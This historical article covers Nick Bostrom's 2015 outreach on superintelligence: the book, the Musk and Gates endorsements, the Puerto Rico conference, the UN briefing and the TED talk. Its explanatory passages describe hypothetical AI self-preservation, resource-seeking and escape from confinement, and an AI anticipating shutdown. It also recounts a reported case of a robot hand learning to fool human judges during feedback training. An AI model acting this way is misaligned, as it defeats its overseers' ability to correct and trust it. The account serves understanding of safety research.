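# Nick Bostrom's public profile in 2015: Puerto Rico, TED, the United Nations and The New Yorker

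## The book and its endorsements by Elon Musk and Bill Gates

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who in 2015 was a professor at Oxford University and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded there ten years earlier. He is best known for his work on what might happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. Oxford University Press published his book on the subject, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in 2014, and over the following year he took its argument to AI researchers in Puerto Rico, the TED audience, diplomats at the United Nations and readers of The New Yorker. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, both recommended the book. They made their remarks over eight months and did not always mean the same thing, though later accounts tend to combine the remarks.

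Bostrom's interest in the subject long predated the book. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 chapter on his career, traces it to the late 1990s, when he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. (Transhumanism favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. That work continued at FHI. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) introduced the institute as a partner in research on how nanotechnology, robotics, AI and other inventions could wipe people out. When someone at a conference asked Bostrom whether new technology should scare us, he said yes, "but scared about the right things."

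### The argument of the book

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Brundage (2015) followed the book's argument in a largely admiring review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom compares several routes to such a mind, including copies of human brains run on computers and genetic enhancement. He considers AI the most plausible because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory and faster processors. He writes that human-level machine intelligence has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

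The next step is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by machines improving machines. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" going into it (the effort and skill spent on improving it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a crossover point the system does most of the improving itself, so optimization power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear. The speed of the explosion therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody in 2014 knew how to measure.

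Speed matters partly because, in Bostrom's view, a very intelligent machine could not be relied on to want sensible things. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, in principle, have counting blades of grass as its only aim. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would probably share some intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, since these help with almost anything. Together the two theses lead to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI instructed to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins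 on heroin drips." Bostrom examines a number of proposed safeguards, including "oracle" systems that only answer questions, and finds most of the intuitive ones surprisingly dangerous. Brundage judged that none of the better ones was close to something an engineer could build.

Brundage also collected objections to the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson sees intelligence as having many good mental modules. On that view, there is no one place to improve it, and no single project should race ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book chapter by chapter, questioned the numerator of Bostrom's fraction, the effort put into improving a system. She found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, questioned the denominator, the difficulty of improving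 the system. He suggested that exponentially growing complexity might stop both machines and people, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Brundage concluded that the book had not settled the matter but had made an explosion a possibility worth serious research.

### What Musk and Gates said, and when

At the start of August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter: "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." Copies of the tweet in news stories are dated Sunday 3 August, but Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* put it on the Saturday. A post late on Saturday evening in America would explain the difference. In a second tweet, also reproduced in Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014), Musk hoped that humans were not "just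 the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called that increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system.) The book was not yet on sale in America, where its release date was 1 September according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a journalist's book on the same danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

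Gates had been much less worried. The forum post *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates* quotes his article on aid to Africa, in which he remarked that some people would put superintelligent computers on a list of future problems, but left them off his own. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, a catalogue of quotes with dates, includes his May 2013 comment on Australian television about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting that AI would advance quickly. Gates said that AI to match the human mind would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says."

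By January 2015 Gates had changed his position. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published on 21 January and copied into a forum post titled *Bill Gates*, he described two threats. One was machines replacing labour fast enough to upset employment, which he thought could become a dramatic problem in 20 to 30 years. The other was "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals that conflict with human ones. He said both deserved study, but he did not want to stop or slow anything down. He placed himself closer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to the Google camp. One reader of the post found this odd because Joy, a computer scientist, had argued in 2000 for halting whole lines of research. Gates mentioned neither Bostrom nor the book.

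Gates did not mention them a week later either, in the statement that newspapers picked up. On 28 January he answered questions from Reddit users, one of whom asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned. Emerj's compiler called it one small mention in a long session.

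Of the two men's endorsements, only Musk's tweets came before the Puerto Rico conference at the beginning of January, so Gates's endorsement cannot have created that opportunity for Bostrom. By the time of the Reddit session, Musk had also promised $10 million for safety research, a gift mentioned that day in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A sentence in Galanos's *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) blurs the timing, reading as though Gates had declared his support in 2014.

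Gates recommended *Superintelligence* on 29 March at the Boao Forum for Asia, in the Chinese province of Hainan. The South China Morning Post reported that he and Musk appeared on a breakfast panel where Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, asked the questions. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very hard, and wanted "vastly more effort" to go into safety than into advancing AI. Gates saw the risk the same way, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), and said he would "highly recommend" that people read the book.

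He also gave an argument of his own, which Newcomb's readers at ABC News the previous summer would have had no hint of.

Gates said that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on "an extremely slow computer" (he pointed at his head) with little memory, and every new copy has to start from nothing. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes these remarks at length. Gates said that once somebody puts that algorithm into silicon, the machine will be at a superhuman level almost immediately, and it can read everything on the internet. He asked of those who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

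The remarks changed slightly as others reported them. China Daily (2015) named the book the same day but attributed a garbled version of the learning-algorithm passage to Musk. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Gates had discussed its research, which overstated his recommendation of the book. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) reported that Gates had called the new research programme at the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's own organisation, "absolutely fantastic."

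Gates recommended *Superintelligence* again in June 2016, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* (Quartz, *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*).

### What a famous reader's recommendation is worth

Gates distinguished between calling a book worth reading and accepting its conclusion. In 2023, he listed Bostrom's book among three on AI that had shaped his thinking, but said he did not "agree with everything the authors say," as quoted in the forum post *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*. He also pointed out that they did not agree with each other.

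Gates's argument at Boao also differed somewhat from Bostrom's. Gates expected superhuman ability almost as soon as a machine could learn as people do. Bostrom took a fast rise seriously but was less certain of it, writing that a slow one "cannot be excluded." Gates offered no answer to Hanson, Grace or Bengio on this point. He also kept citing his agreement with Musk, so their endorsements do not count as independent.

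The endorsements show only that Musk and Gates, who both had long experience of building technology companies, thought the problem deserved attention, and that Gates, at least, had become more worried since 2013. The book may have contributed to that, though in his 2015 statements he never credited it with changing his mind.

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) argued that specialists' opinions should count for more than Gates's. Days before Gates's Reddit session, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. Horvitz's view deserves more weight on what AI systems could do in 2015 than on how a far more capable machine would behave, because building present systems gives only partial experience of the latter. A decade later, *Why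 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has taken the case against the celebrities furthest. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos calls them "expanding experts," people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority in another. The study compiles a chronology of their warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traces the effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concludes that AI experts were largely missing from the debate. The chronology is evidence of whose views were heard, but not of what governments would have written without the warnings or whether the warnings were right.

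For the later thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They complained that hype leads people to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver, yet many admitted exaggerating a little themselves to win funding. The thesis also lists Bostrom's ties to other institutes, including seats on the scientific advisory boards of the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In April 2015 those two institutes and FHI, all linked to Bostrom, each publicised what Gates had said at Boao.

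The summary of Galanos's 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, also criticizes the book, describing it as resting on "suspicious data in terms of expertise," presumably a reference to the surveys of expert opinion that Bostrom cites. Brundage had found the same part of the book "notably clear and level-headed." Bostrom acknowledged the limits of expert forecasts and concluded from them only that the topic deserved a closer look, a conclusion that does not require very good data.

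### The press, and Bostrom's complaint about it

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best measurement from the period of whether all this made the public more afraid of AI. The second author is the same Horvitz of Microsoft. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence," "AI" or "robot." Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic on a five-point scale, and marked any specific hopes or concerns.

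Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, and over the thirty years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. A program trained on the newspaper data detected a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

That tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. To avoid missing cases, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if a single worker had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The study also provides no way to separate the effect of Bostrom's book or Musk's tweet from everything else that happened in those years, and the boom in coverage began nearly five years before either.

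Bostrom was unhappy with the quality of the discussion. In January 2015 the website Edge published answers to its annual question, which that year was what people thought about machines that think. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, began by criticizing how people discuss the subject. He wrote that most were "too quick to form an opinion," reduced any complex new idea to a familiar cliché, and for "some bizarre reason" kept bringing up science fiction films and novels. He had grounds for the last complaint, since International Business Times' *Elon Musk*, reporting Musk's tweet, had said that *Superintelligence* "involves a robot uprising." Brundage gave a different example, the opinion pieces that set out to refute Gates and Musk by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom agreed that current AI could not do much, but he argued that the control problem might take so long to solve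 that work should start decades early. His complaint about quick opinions also applies to admirers who responded in tweets.

Bostrom made four short points in the essay. He wrote that machines were bad at thinking outside narrow domains, but would probably one day be better at it than people. Nobody knew when this would happen, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. The result could well be the best or the worst thing ever to happen in human history. He allowed that the control problem might have an easy solution, or that things might go well without any special effort. Meanwhile, he thought it most useful to bring talented people into the tiny field working on the problem, especially from mathematics and theoretical computer science,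 and "maybe philosophy." He noted that the first large meeting to draw up a technical research agenda for AI safety would have just taken place by the time the essay appeared.

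## The talks to AI researchers in Puerto Rico and diplomats at the United Nations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Max Tegmark and four others had founded the year before, held that meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) put the attendance at about 80. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share talks without the speakers' permission, so outsiders know about the meeting mostly from the programme, the slides that speakers released and attendees' recollections.

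Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economics of AI, the law, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and what would happen after that. Bostrom spoke on the last topic, late on Sunday 4 January, in a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The other speakers were Elon Musk, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had helped to pay for the conference. Tegmark had worried about putting AI researchers in a room with people who warned about AI. He said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that someone had advised him to slip Valium into the drinks, but that by Bostrom's session "people were ready to listen to each other."

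### Bostrom's slides

Bostrom covered his book quickly in his slides, titled *The Road Ahead*. He showed a table of expert forecasts and a graph of a machine passing human level, then summed up the book in six bullet points, ending with the warning that things could easily go wrong "in non-obvious ways." His examples included "wire-heading," in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the job the signal is meant to reward, and "mind crime," meaning harm to conscious minds simulated by a computer.

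He then said people had to take three steps: recognise that a problem exists, recognise that it is not trivial, and care enough about what happens. On the next slide he extended the third step to caring about what happens "to humanity's cosmic endowment," the resources of the reachable universe that later generations could use. People should then proceed to "some wise course of action." That ending is vague, perhaps deliberately, but the steps separate different kinds of disagreement. A researcher who expects safety to come easily accepts the first step but not the second. The third is a moral claim, and the extended version is demanding because it concerns people who may never exist. Most of what Bostrom went on to propose does not need the extended version, because a catastrophe for people already alive would be reason enough.

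His list of what needed doing was more practical. He wanted theoretical progress on the control problem, and collaboration between AI developers and the AI safety community so that they would understand and trust each other. The list was largely a plan for building a profession. He wanted to create safety experts whom companies could hire, make serious projects aware enough of the risk to want them, and keep the field orderly enough for outsiders to tell good work from bad. He also wanted to promote a sense of ethical responsibility and look for deals that would leave all parties better off. Bostrom drew a separate "strategy track" for policy work, but his list included no request for companies to slow down or governments to pass laws.

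For the technical work he listed research directions by the people pursuing them:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley, had fifteen entries. One was corrigibility, which means designing a system that does not resist correction.
- His own institute, FHI, was working on tripwires (methods of containing a system by detecting danger signs), on oracle systems, and on "indirect normativity," or giving a machine a procedure for finding out what is right instead of a finished list of values.
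- Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.
- Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed "approval-directed agents," which choose the actions their overseer would approve of.

Most of these were names for open problems. Russell's and Christiano's entries are both forms of value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and acts on it. Bostrom's final slide listed places that needed support over the next two years, with FHI at the top.

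### The common good principle

Between the list and the research directions, Bostrom presented what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals." He added that the principle allowed commercial rewards for work along the way, which was important reassurance for the people there from Google, DeepMind and other companies.

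Two years later the principle reappeared, almost word for word, as the last of the 23 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The 2017 version reverses Bostrom's two clauses, putting the ethical ideals first, adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization," and omits his remark about commercial rewards. The text of a California resolution on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, repeats this version.

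The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute's staff drafted the principles. They distilled a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the people attending a conference that year, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The common good principle is easy to support because it does not specify whose ideals count as widely shared, or who would stop a project that ignored them. Signing the list did not commit anyone to Bostrom's priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses.

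### What had changed since 2009

Selman, who spoke in the same session as Bostrom, could describe firsthand how opinion had moved. In 2008 and 2009 he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. The panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that considered these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Still, the panellists favoured more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion"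 so that people could study it. David McAllester, who headed the long-term group, told The New Yorker that 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years "feels like hubris to me."

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman told the Puerto Rico audience that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because of progress in machine perception. For fifty years researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the sights and sounds, and now systems were beginning to see and hear. Few had predicted that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data, would work once computers became powerful enough. Selman did not mention Bostrom's book in this explanation. If he was right, results in their own field had already unsettled the people Bostrom was speaking to.

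Selman also told them there was "no consensus on what should be done." The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them.

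### The open letter

The participants agreed on an open letter, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced on 11 January with more than 70 signatories (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They never used the word "superintelligence" and referred to dangers only as "potential pitfalls."

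*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the document behind the letter, goes further than the letter does. It begins with nearer problems, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then explains how a machine can meet its specification and still misbehave. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, and able to empty its own container, will keep dumping and collecting the same dirt. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also argue that a "non-negligible" chance of building systems that surpass people at most mental tasks is enough to justify a modest research effort, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. Bostrom's conclusion that the subject deserved early work needs little more support than this argument provides, but his claims about a fast takeoff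 and human extinction need much more.

The letter's breadth helps to explain why its signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Horvitz, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion. FLI eventually counted more than 8,000 signatures, which show wide support for research on reliable AI but are weak evidence of how many people accepted Bostrom's argument. Bostrom himself saw a danger in this breadth. He told The New Yorker he feared that researchers' growing interest in immediate problems, such as privacy and driverless cars, would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term," though he allowed that it might also build bridges.

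### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. FLI says the researchers' agreement moved him to give the money, and Musk cited "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." But he had been warning about AI since at least his tweet the previous August, so the conference more likely gave him a programme to fund than caused his concern.

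Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Owain Evans, then finishing a doctorate at MIT, planned to work on a weakness in value learning. Programs that infer people's preferences from their choices usually assume that people choose well, so a program might infer from someone's procrastination that the person likes putting things off. Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI, proposed systems that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen and ask humans for help.

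The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom, which was to develop policies for governments and companies before anyone built a superintelligent machine. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom said that amid all the talk about AI, Musk had "decided to actually do something about it." According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), a page that FLI later updated, the centre's main research programme became the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the updated version, Jade Leung, a researcher there, admitted that the team did not yet have robust policy recommendations for the near term.

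Several of the places on Bostrom's last slide received money: FHI, MIRI, CSER through the joint centre, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which he had listed for finding talent. Bostrom also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, which raises the question of how open the competition was. The best outside evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added $1,186,000 and sent people to the final review meeting. It was not fully independent, since Howie Lempel, who led its review, had also been in Puerto Rico. Its staff thought the panel had judged on quality, without unduly favouring either established academics or the existing safety groups. However, they found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's information had implied, and noted that some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Deep learning was "somewhat under-represented"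 among the winners, even though it had done much to change researchers' minds.

### Nate Soares's account

Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, wrote that summer in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that January 2015, the month of the conference, was "the turning point." A year earlier, by his count, fewer than five people had worked full-time on making AI's goals match human ones. He had arrived in Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead.

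Soares had an incentive to tell it this way, because he published the piece the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, and MIRI had just received $300,000 in FLI grants. His surprise is still some evidence, because he knew the objections well and had expected to hear them. He also listed things that others could check, such as AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics. His "consensus" is compatible with Selman's "no consensus" if the agreement covered only the need for research, which the letter asked for.

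Comparing the two meetings can also exaggerate the shift, because the 2009 panellists were leading AI researchers, while the guests in Puerto Rico included staff from FHI, MIRI and CSER who worked on AI risk. The change in the views of someone like Selman, who attended both, is better evidence than the difference in overall opinion between the meetings.

### The briefing at the United Nations

In September, Bostrom joined a panel in London whose audience included members of the British parliament, and on 7 October he spoke at the United Nations headquarters in New York. UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute both give that date for the UN talk, and an Oxford announcement dated 12 October places the event "last week." Some accounts give the wrong date, including Gizmodo's, which puts the talk on 14 October, the day Tegmark (2015) posted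 the video in *AI safety at the United Nations*.

It was a side event during the General Assembly. UNICRI and Georgia's mission to the UN had organised it to discuss national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and AI was not its main subject. Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support and wanted to help others do the same. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) records 130 participants from more than 65 countries. In the video, Tegmark begins nearly two hours in, and Bostrom follows about twenty minutes later.

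Bostrom began with existential risk in general. He told the delegates that human activity threatened humanity's future over the next century far more than natural disasters did, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). People had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but this century would "introduce entirely new phenomena." Humanity's long survival is strong evidence that the natural risks are small. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if nature had carried even a one per cent chance of extinction per century, they would have had roughly two chances in a billion of lasting this long. That record does not show how large the new risks are, so Bostrom had to rely on reasoning about technologies that did not yet exist.

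He then turned to superintelligence. Some ways of controlling it come easily to mind, he said, but "on closer examination, turn out to fail." People would also need working controls before they built the machine. His requests, as Gizmodo reported them, closely followed his Puerto Rico slides, which he had written for the people who build AI. He asked for a research field devoted to the control problem, for top mathematicians and computer scientists to join it, for close work between AI developers and safety researchers, and for every long-range AI project to adopt the common good principle. Diplomats could fund or encourage research, but Gizmodo's report mentions no treaty, law or inspection for them to negotiate.

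UNICRI's staff worried about a different danger, that terrorists would find AI and robotics attractive, especially autonomous machines that could deliver chemical, biological or nuclear material. Such a machine would do what its user wants, so solving Bostrom's control problem would not help and might even give terrorists a more dependable weapon. Stopping terrorists depends on policing and on limiting who can get the technology, while the control problem is a matter of design.

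UNICRI's later work mostly followed its own concern. UNICRI has given both 2014 and early 2015 as the start of its programme on AI and robotics, so Bostrom's briefing did not start it. In December 2015 Georgia's ambassador, who chaired a group of countries concerned with the same chemical, biological and nuclear risks, took up the aim of raising governments' awareness of what AI could do, according to slides from UNICRI (2016). In September 2016 UNICRI's director announced plans for a permanent centre, which opened in The Hague in 2017, according to UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. The centre is still active in 2026. In September of that year, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

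## The TED talk and its argument

Between the conference in Puerto Rico and the briefing at the United Nations, Bostrom made his case to a far larger audience through TED, an organisation that films short talks and puts them online for free. He spoke at its annual conference in Vancouver in March 2015, and TED posted the sixteen-and-a-half-minute talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015), on 27 April. An undated copy of its TED page gives 4,632,705 views, and an undated page for the YouTube version gives 2.7 million. The two counts may overlap, and neither shows how many people watched to the end.

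### From an ape's brain to superintelligence

Bostrom began by saying that modern life is not normal. If the Earth were one year old, he said in the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds. (The usual figure of 200,000 years for our species gives about 23 minutes, which does not affect the point.) He attributed the recent burst of growth to technology, and technology to the brain. To show how little the brain had to change, he showed pictures of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a physicist famous for his work on string theory. Their brains are "basically the same thing," he said, though one is larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. He argued that the differences cannot be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor and complicated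 mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Yet those differences took us "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles." He concluded that any further change to whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

This argument leaves out accumulated knowledge, which each generation passes on through language and teaching. People had modern brains for most of those 200,000 years but built no missiles and developed no string theory, because they lacked that knowledge. A better brain was necessary for the missiles but not sufficient, and a machine with a better design might also need time and experiments before it changed much. Bostrom could reply that a machine can read everything people have already written, as Gates pointed out at Boao that same month, but reading does not replace experiments.

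He then described how AI had changed. Programmers used to write knowledge into their systems item by item, which made the systems useful for some purposes but brittle. By 2015 researchers were writing algorithms that learn, often from raw sights and sounds, so the same system could learn any game on the Atari console. Bostrom admitted that AI was still nowhere near a person's ability to learn and plan across different domains, because the brain had "algorithmic tricks" that engineers could not yet match. He gave the experts' median estimate of when AI would reach that ability, 2040 or 2050, and added that "nobody really knows."

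He was more confident about the physical limits. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at a gigahertz or more, at least five million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures are good evidence that machines much more capable than brains are possible, but they can't be used to predict when the software will arrive. The transistors of 2015 already ran at those speeds, yet by Bostrom's own account computers could not match a person, so they must have lacked something other than raw speed.

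Bostrom then delivered the passage that both CSER and the Future of Life Institute reprinted. He said most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Ed Witten or Einstein at the other. In his own picture, AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, reaches the level of a chimpanzee after many more, and eventually gets to the village idiot, "and a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten."

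The argument that a machine would cross that last stretch quickly depends on the brains being similar. If Kanzi and Witten are close together, two humans must be closer still, and a machine that has climbed all the way from zero should soon cross the gap between them. But the distance between two brains reflects how many changes evolution had to make starting from an ape. Engineers start from somewhere else, and a change that was small for evolution may be hard for them. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Bostrom had just described systems that could learn to translate between languages, which no mouse can do, yet he thought it would take many years to build a machine that gets around a cluttered room as well as a mouse. If machines acquire abilities in a different order from animals, a machine could be much better than Witten at some tasks and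 worse than the village idiot at others.

Bostrom next discussed power. Pound for pound, he said, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on the chimpanzees themselves. Humans could end up in the same position with a superintelligence, whether it took a few moments or thirty years to surpass them.

### The smile and King Midas

Bostrom wanted his audience to think of intelligence as an "optimization process," something that steers the future towards particular outcomes, instead of imagining robots from films. A machine could be very good at this without having a goal that people would find worthwhile. He called this idea the orthogonality thesis in his book.

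Bostrom's main example was an AI with the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it makes people smile by doing useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds a more effective method, which is to take control of the world and stick electrodes into people's facial muscles "to cause constant, beaming grins."

The machine's goal stays the same as it becomes more powerful, but it can do more things. When it is weak, the action that produces the most smiles probably also makes people happy, because its only methods are jokes and favours. New options can never reduce the number of smiles it can produce, since it can still take all the old actions. They can lead it to make people less happy, however, because it does not count happiness. So a goal can work well in every test of a weak machine and still be disastrous in a strong one.

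In a second example, an AI turns the planet into a giant computer to solve a hard mathematical problem. Here people are a threat as well as an obstacle, because they might stop the machine before it finds the answer. Bostrom compared these outcomes to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish left out nearly everything he cared about, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too.

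One objection is that a superintelligent machine would know that nobody wanted electrodes. Bostrom can accept this, because knowing what people meant only helps if the machine also aims to do what they meant. His examples depend more on the word "maximize." A machine built to make one person smile once would have little reason to take over the world. Bostrom concluded that if people build a powerful process to maximize some objective, they had better define the objective so that it "incorporates everything you care about." He called the smiles and the giant computer "cartoon examples." He did not discuss whether engineers would build such a maximizer, and a critic could reasonably challenge him on this.

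He also doubted that people could rely on switching off or confining a superintelligence, because it could anticipate their plans as an intelligent opponent would.

### Value learning and the case for starting early

Bostrom concluded that the machine would have to share our values, so that it would be safe even after escaping. He was "actually fairly optimistic" about this. Nobody would have to write down everything people care about, let alone in a programming language, which he called "a task beyond hopeless." The machine would use its intelligence to learn what people value, and its designers would motivate it to pursue those values or to do what it predicted people would approve of. Its values would have to match ours in unforeseen situations as well as in familiar ones where people can check its behaviour.

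Developers now do something close to the second version. In 2017 Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents Bostrom had listed in Puerto Rico, published a training method with colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the system practises until that program gives it high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone writing down what counts as a backflip. Developers still use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

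The researchers also encountered a minor version of the smile problem. They wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people judging the clips thought it had succeeded. It had learned to do what they would approve of, given what they could see. Bostrom had mentioned pursuing people's values and doing what they would approve of almost interchangeably, but the two differ whenever the people judging can be fooled, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at fooling them.

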